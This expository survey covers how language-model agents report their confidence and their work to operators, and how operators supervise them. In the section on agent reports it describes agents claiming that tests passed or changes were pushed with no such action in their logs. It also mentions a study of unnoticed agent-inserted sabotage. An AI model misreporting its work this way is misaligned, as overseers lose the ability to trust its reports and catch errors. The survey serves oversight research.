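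It makes sense to send fewer requests to someone who ignores them, since each one takes her attention. But the person who ignores warnings is also the most likely to miss an error, and the message she gets is that nothing is wrong. The software could instead stay silent, or keep a small confidence bar on the screen and send requests only in the worst cases. Silence can also mislead her if she takes it to mean that all is well. Warmsley and colleagues describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada that chooses when to show its confidence by predicting how the figure will affect reliance. Even if every figure it shows is accurate, the user has to know that a missing figure doesn't mean high confidence.

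According to Ahmed and colleagues, participants in a separate 2015 symposium on deceptive machines, part of the same series, seemed to agree that some deception is acceptable against adversaries, as in war or espionage. That argument doesn't extend to an operator, who is on the same side as the machine and may be responsible for what it does. A panel there also debated whether only humans can deceive, because machines have no obligations to violate. If so, the people who designed or ordered a deliberately skewed confidence report are deceiving the operators, and they should answer for the decisions operators make because of it.

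## Confidence reported in words by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in many steps. To fix a bug, a coding agent may read files, edit them and run tests, and the model receives the result of each action before it produces the next action. The operator is often a developer who types a request, turns to other work and comes back to a message describing what the agent did.

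The truck's planner had an explicit model of the roads, so its software could simulate a delivery thousands of times and count the successes. A coding agent usually has no simulator for the bug it is fixing, so its confidence has to come from the language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that research on trust in automation assumes a display that somebody designed, whereas the process that produces an agent's actions also writes its plan and final summary. If the model has misunderstood the bug, the summary may repeat the misunderstanding in fluent prose.

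### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Software can turn these probabilities into a bottom-up confidence score. One such score, perplexity, is 2 if the model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.5, and falls towards 1 as the model becomes more certain. But perplexity measures certainty about wording. The model may split the probability between "Check the settings" and "look at the configuration", even though both lead to the same action, and it can be nearly certain of the next word in a wrong command.

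Agreement between repeated samples is also bottom-up. The software runs the task several times, and if seven runs out of eight give the same answer, confidence is high. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one, and the software can't compare answers until the runs have finished. Runs that rely on the same mistaken web page will also give the same wrong answer.

The third method is to ask the agent to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This stated confidence is top-down in that it refers to the operator's goal, but the agent generates the number as text, without running simulations. On a screen, an agent's 80% would look the same as a truck's 80% based on 10,000 simulated deliveries.

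In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared all three on research tasks, in which agents searched the web for answers to hard questions. They used five models and 646 questions, with eight runs per question. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC measures resolution, not calibration, so an agent that reported 99% for every success and 98% for every failure would score 1.

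Stated confidence at the last step did best, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity at the last step scored between 0.48 and 0.85, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers computed agreement for two of the models, and it did worse than stated confidence except on one set of expert-level questions. This ranking may not hold for weaker models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested a much smaller model and found that token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did, until he trained the model.

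### Predictions before, during and after the work

An AUROC of 0.85 is useful, but it was measured on runs that had already finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for predictions at every stage of 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro collection. One copy of a model attempted each task, and a second copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the existing code but not run it. During the attempt it saw the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. The table gives the average prediction, with the AUROC in brackets.

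| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Prediction before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, in an ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

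Nearly every average prediction is far too high. The predictions fell during the work by about the same amount for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the drop is little evidence of growing realism. With only 100 tasks, most of the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

An operator who knew each model's success rate could forecast its results better by using that rate for every task than by relying on the model's own predictions. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a constant forecast of 35% gives a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while the model's predictions before and after the work scored between 0.31 and 0.40. The other two models' predictions also scored worse than constant forecasts. However, the operator would need to know the success rate beforehand, and it changes with the kind of task.

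Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its predictions and cost about twice as much as an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them equally for good and bad changes. Kaddour and colleagues found that applying a standard statistical correction to the ordinary predictions gave much better calibration than telling the reviewer to look for bugs. But such a correction doesn't change the order of the predictions. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected predictions would be close to 35%, so they would be calibrated but have little resolution.

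An earlier experiment found the opposite trend. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to predict, after every action on 499 programming tasks, whether they would succeed. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The difference may be partly because these agents rated their own unfinished work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second copy of the agent. The models and tasks also differed.

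Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of programming jobs, with $1 for a success and a $1 penalty for a failure. Each model could solve about half the jobs. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs after repeated failures and made almost no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half. An agent that decides when to call an operator could also be overconfident and call too rarely, even if it follows a sensible rule.

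In Li and colleagues' tests on research tasks, predictions made halfway through a run were poor, with no measure averaging an AUROC above 0.60. A plausible explanation they give is that agents often switched from one line of search to another, on average 8.5 times per run in one set of questions, so an early confidence figure described a search that the agent later dropped. Averaged over models and question sets, about 62 runs in 100 failed. An operator who checked every finished run with a stated confidence below 90% would check about 54 runs in 100 and find 47 of the 62 failures. The same rule applied at the halfway point would flag about 93 runs in 100. Restarting finished runs that had low confidence worked better than making the agent reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

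Coding agents change files as they go, so their early steps constrain later ones. Li and colleagues tested three models on a set of command-line tasks and found an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. That is better than Kaddour and colleagues found for programming, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even when an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, combining it across steps may not give calibrated confidence for the whole task. As with the truck's modules, the chance that every step goes right depends on how much errors tend to occur together. In the paper's tests of four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

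Training can improve the estimate. In Hathidara's method, the agent attempts a task and states its confidence *c* at every step. When the attempt ends, each step earns

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, and its average is highest when the agent reports its true chance. If that chance is 30%, reporting 30% earns 0.79 on average and reporting 90% earns 0.43.

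On recorded runs of household tasks, text games and online shopping, training raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain is less impressive than it looks, because a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and beat the trained agent in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed the effect of those two factors, the trained agent still scored between 0.63 and 0.81. In a live test on the household tasks, the agent's confidence at the first step separated tasks it would fail from tasks it would complete, but its confidence was much weaker at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. It would therefore help an operator more in deciding which tasks to hand over than in deciding when to stop one.

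### What readers take from the words

A model may have a good internal estimate of whether its answer is right but fail to convey it to the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information is lost, using models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

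The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures how well people made that distinction, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

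Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning is more useful to an operator who can send work back or ask for a second attempt. The matching cases were selected from existing data, and no participant used a system whose words matched its confidence throughout.

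Language models don't reliably choose words that match their confidence without careful prompting. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedging expressions such as "probably" and "might", with human readers' scores for how much confidence each conveys. Most models' hedges were a poor guide to their accuracy, but careful prompting made them as good a guide as other methods.

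### What agents put in their reports

The question-and-answer experiments gave people one short explanation at a time, but a coding agent's final report has to cover dozens of actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 355,942 recorded actions from 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. They compared the agent's plan, its final report and the log that the surrounding software records automatically.

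On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers also had a language model read each report and list the types of action it implied. They scored the list against the log using F1, a measure lowered by both missing and invented items. The average was 0.20, which is the basis for the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of what the agent did.

Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length could cover no more than 7% of the log. A reader who listed four or five actions, all correctly, would have an F1 of 0.13 to 0.16, and the median score was 0.14. An operator needs to know whether the bug is fixed and what evidence there is for it, and doesn't want to read about 59 actions.

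Agents sometimes make claims that their logs do not support. In one report, an agent claimed that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. It is hard to say how common this is, because the language model that checked the harder claims against the log accepted 67% of a sample, while a person accepted 36% of the same claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from their overall count of unsupported claims.

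They also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. They sorted planned steps, logged actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

where a claim fits only if it appears in the right order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but only reads and writes. If its report describes all three, the whole report fits the plan and two thirds of it fits the log, so repair is one third.

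The median repair was 0 in the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). When an agent had kept to its plan, its report was usually closer to the log. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records. The correlation may still be somewhat inflated, because misclassifying an action makes the log look less like both the plan and the report.

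Operators also can't identify problems from how complete an agent's report is. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions that reports left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Supervising several agents

Unlike with a perception-based display, an operator has to read a written report and judge its claims before she knows where to look. Adults typically read about 238 words a minute, so six 200-word reports take her about five minutes. A false "all tests pass" looks the same as a true one, and a longer explanation may be more convincing.

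Agents also write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an adult reader. It also cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had inserted sabotage. Even with explicit warnings on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observes that existing tools for overseeing agents are generally built for users who have the time and motivation for deliberate inspection.

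Long and colleagues built a dashboard that an operator can take in at a glance. It shows the state of each coding agent and brings forward those that need attention, such as those waiting for an answer. The dashboard is part of a tool that also helps developers plan and keeps logs. Sixteen developers did short programming jobs with and without the whole tool. They completed jobs at a 63% higher rate with it and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

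Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a glance display for agents, but it tested agents' states rather than their chances of success. An agent that has finished with a wrong answer needs attention as much as one waiting for input, but its state alone won't show that the answer is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests an overview of outcomes that stays visible and updates as the agent progresses.

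Such an overview could easily include a bar showing each agent's confidence. As with a truck's estimate, the software should first correct the figure against records of similar tasks. For research tasks, it would make sense to show the bar only after a run has finished. If the corrected figures barely differ between good and bad runs, as with GPT-5.2-Codex, the bars will be about the same length and the operator will need another way to tell the runs apart.

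Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome that an agent claims but that no action in its log verified. If a report states that the tests pass, software can look for a test run after the last edit and put a mark beside the agent's name if there isn't one. The operator could see this mark without reading the report, although a test run shows only that the code passed those tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and similarly recommends building tests and checks of the system's state into agents.
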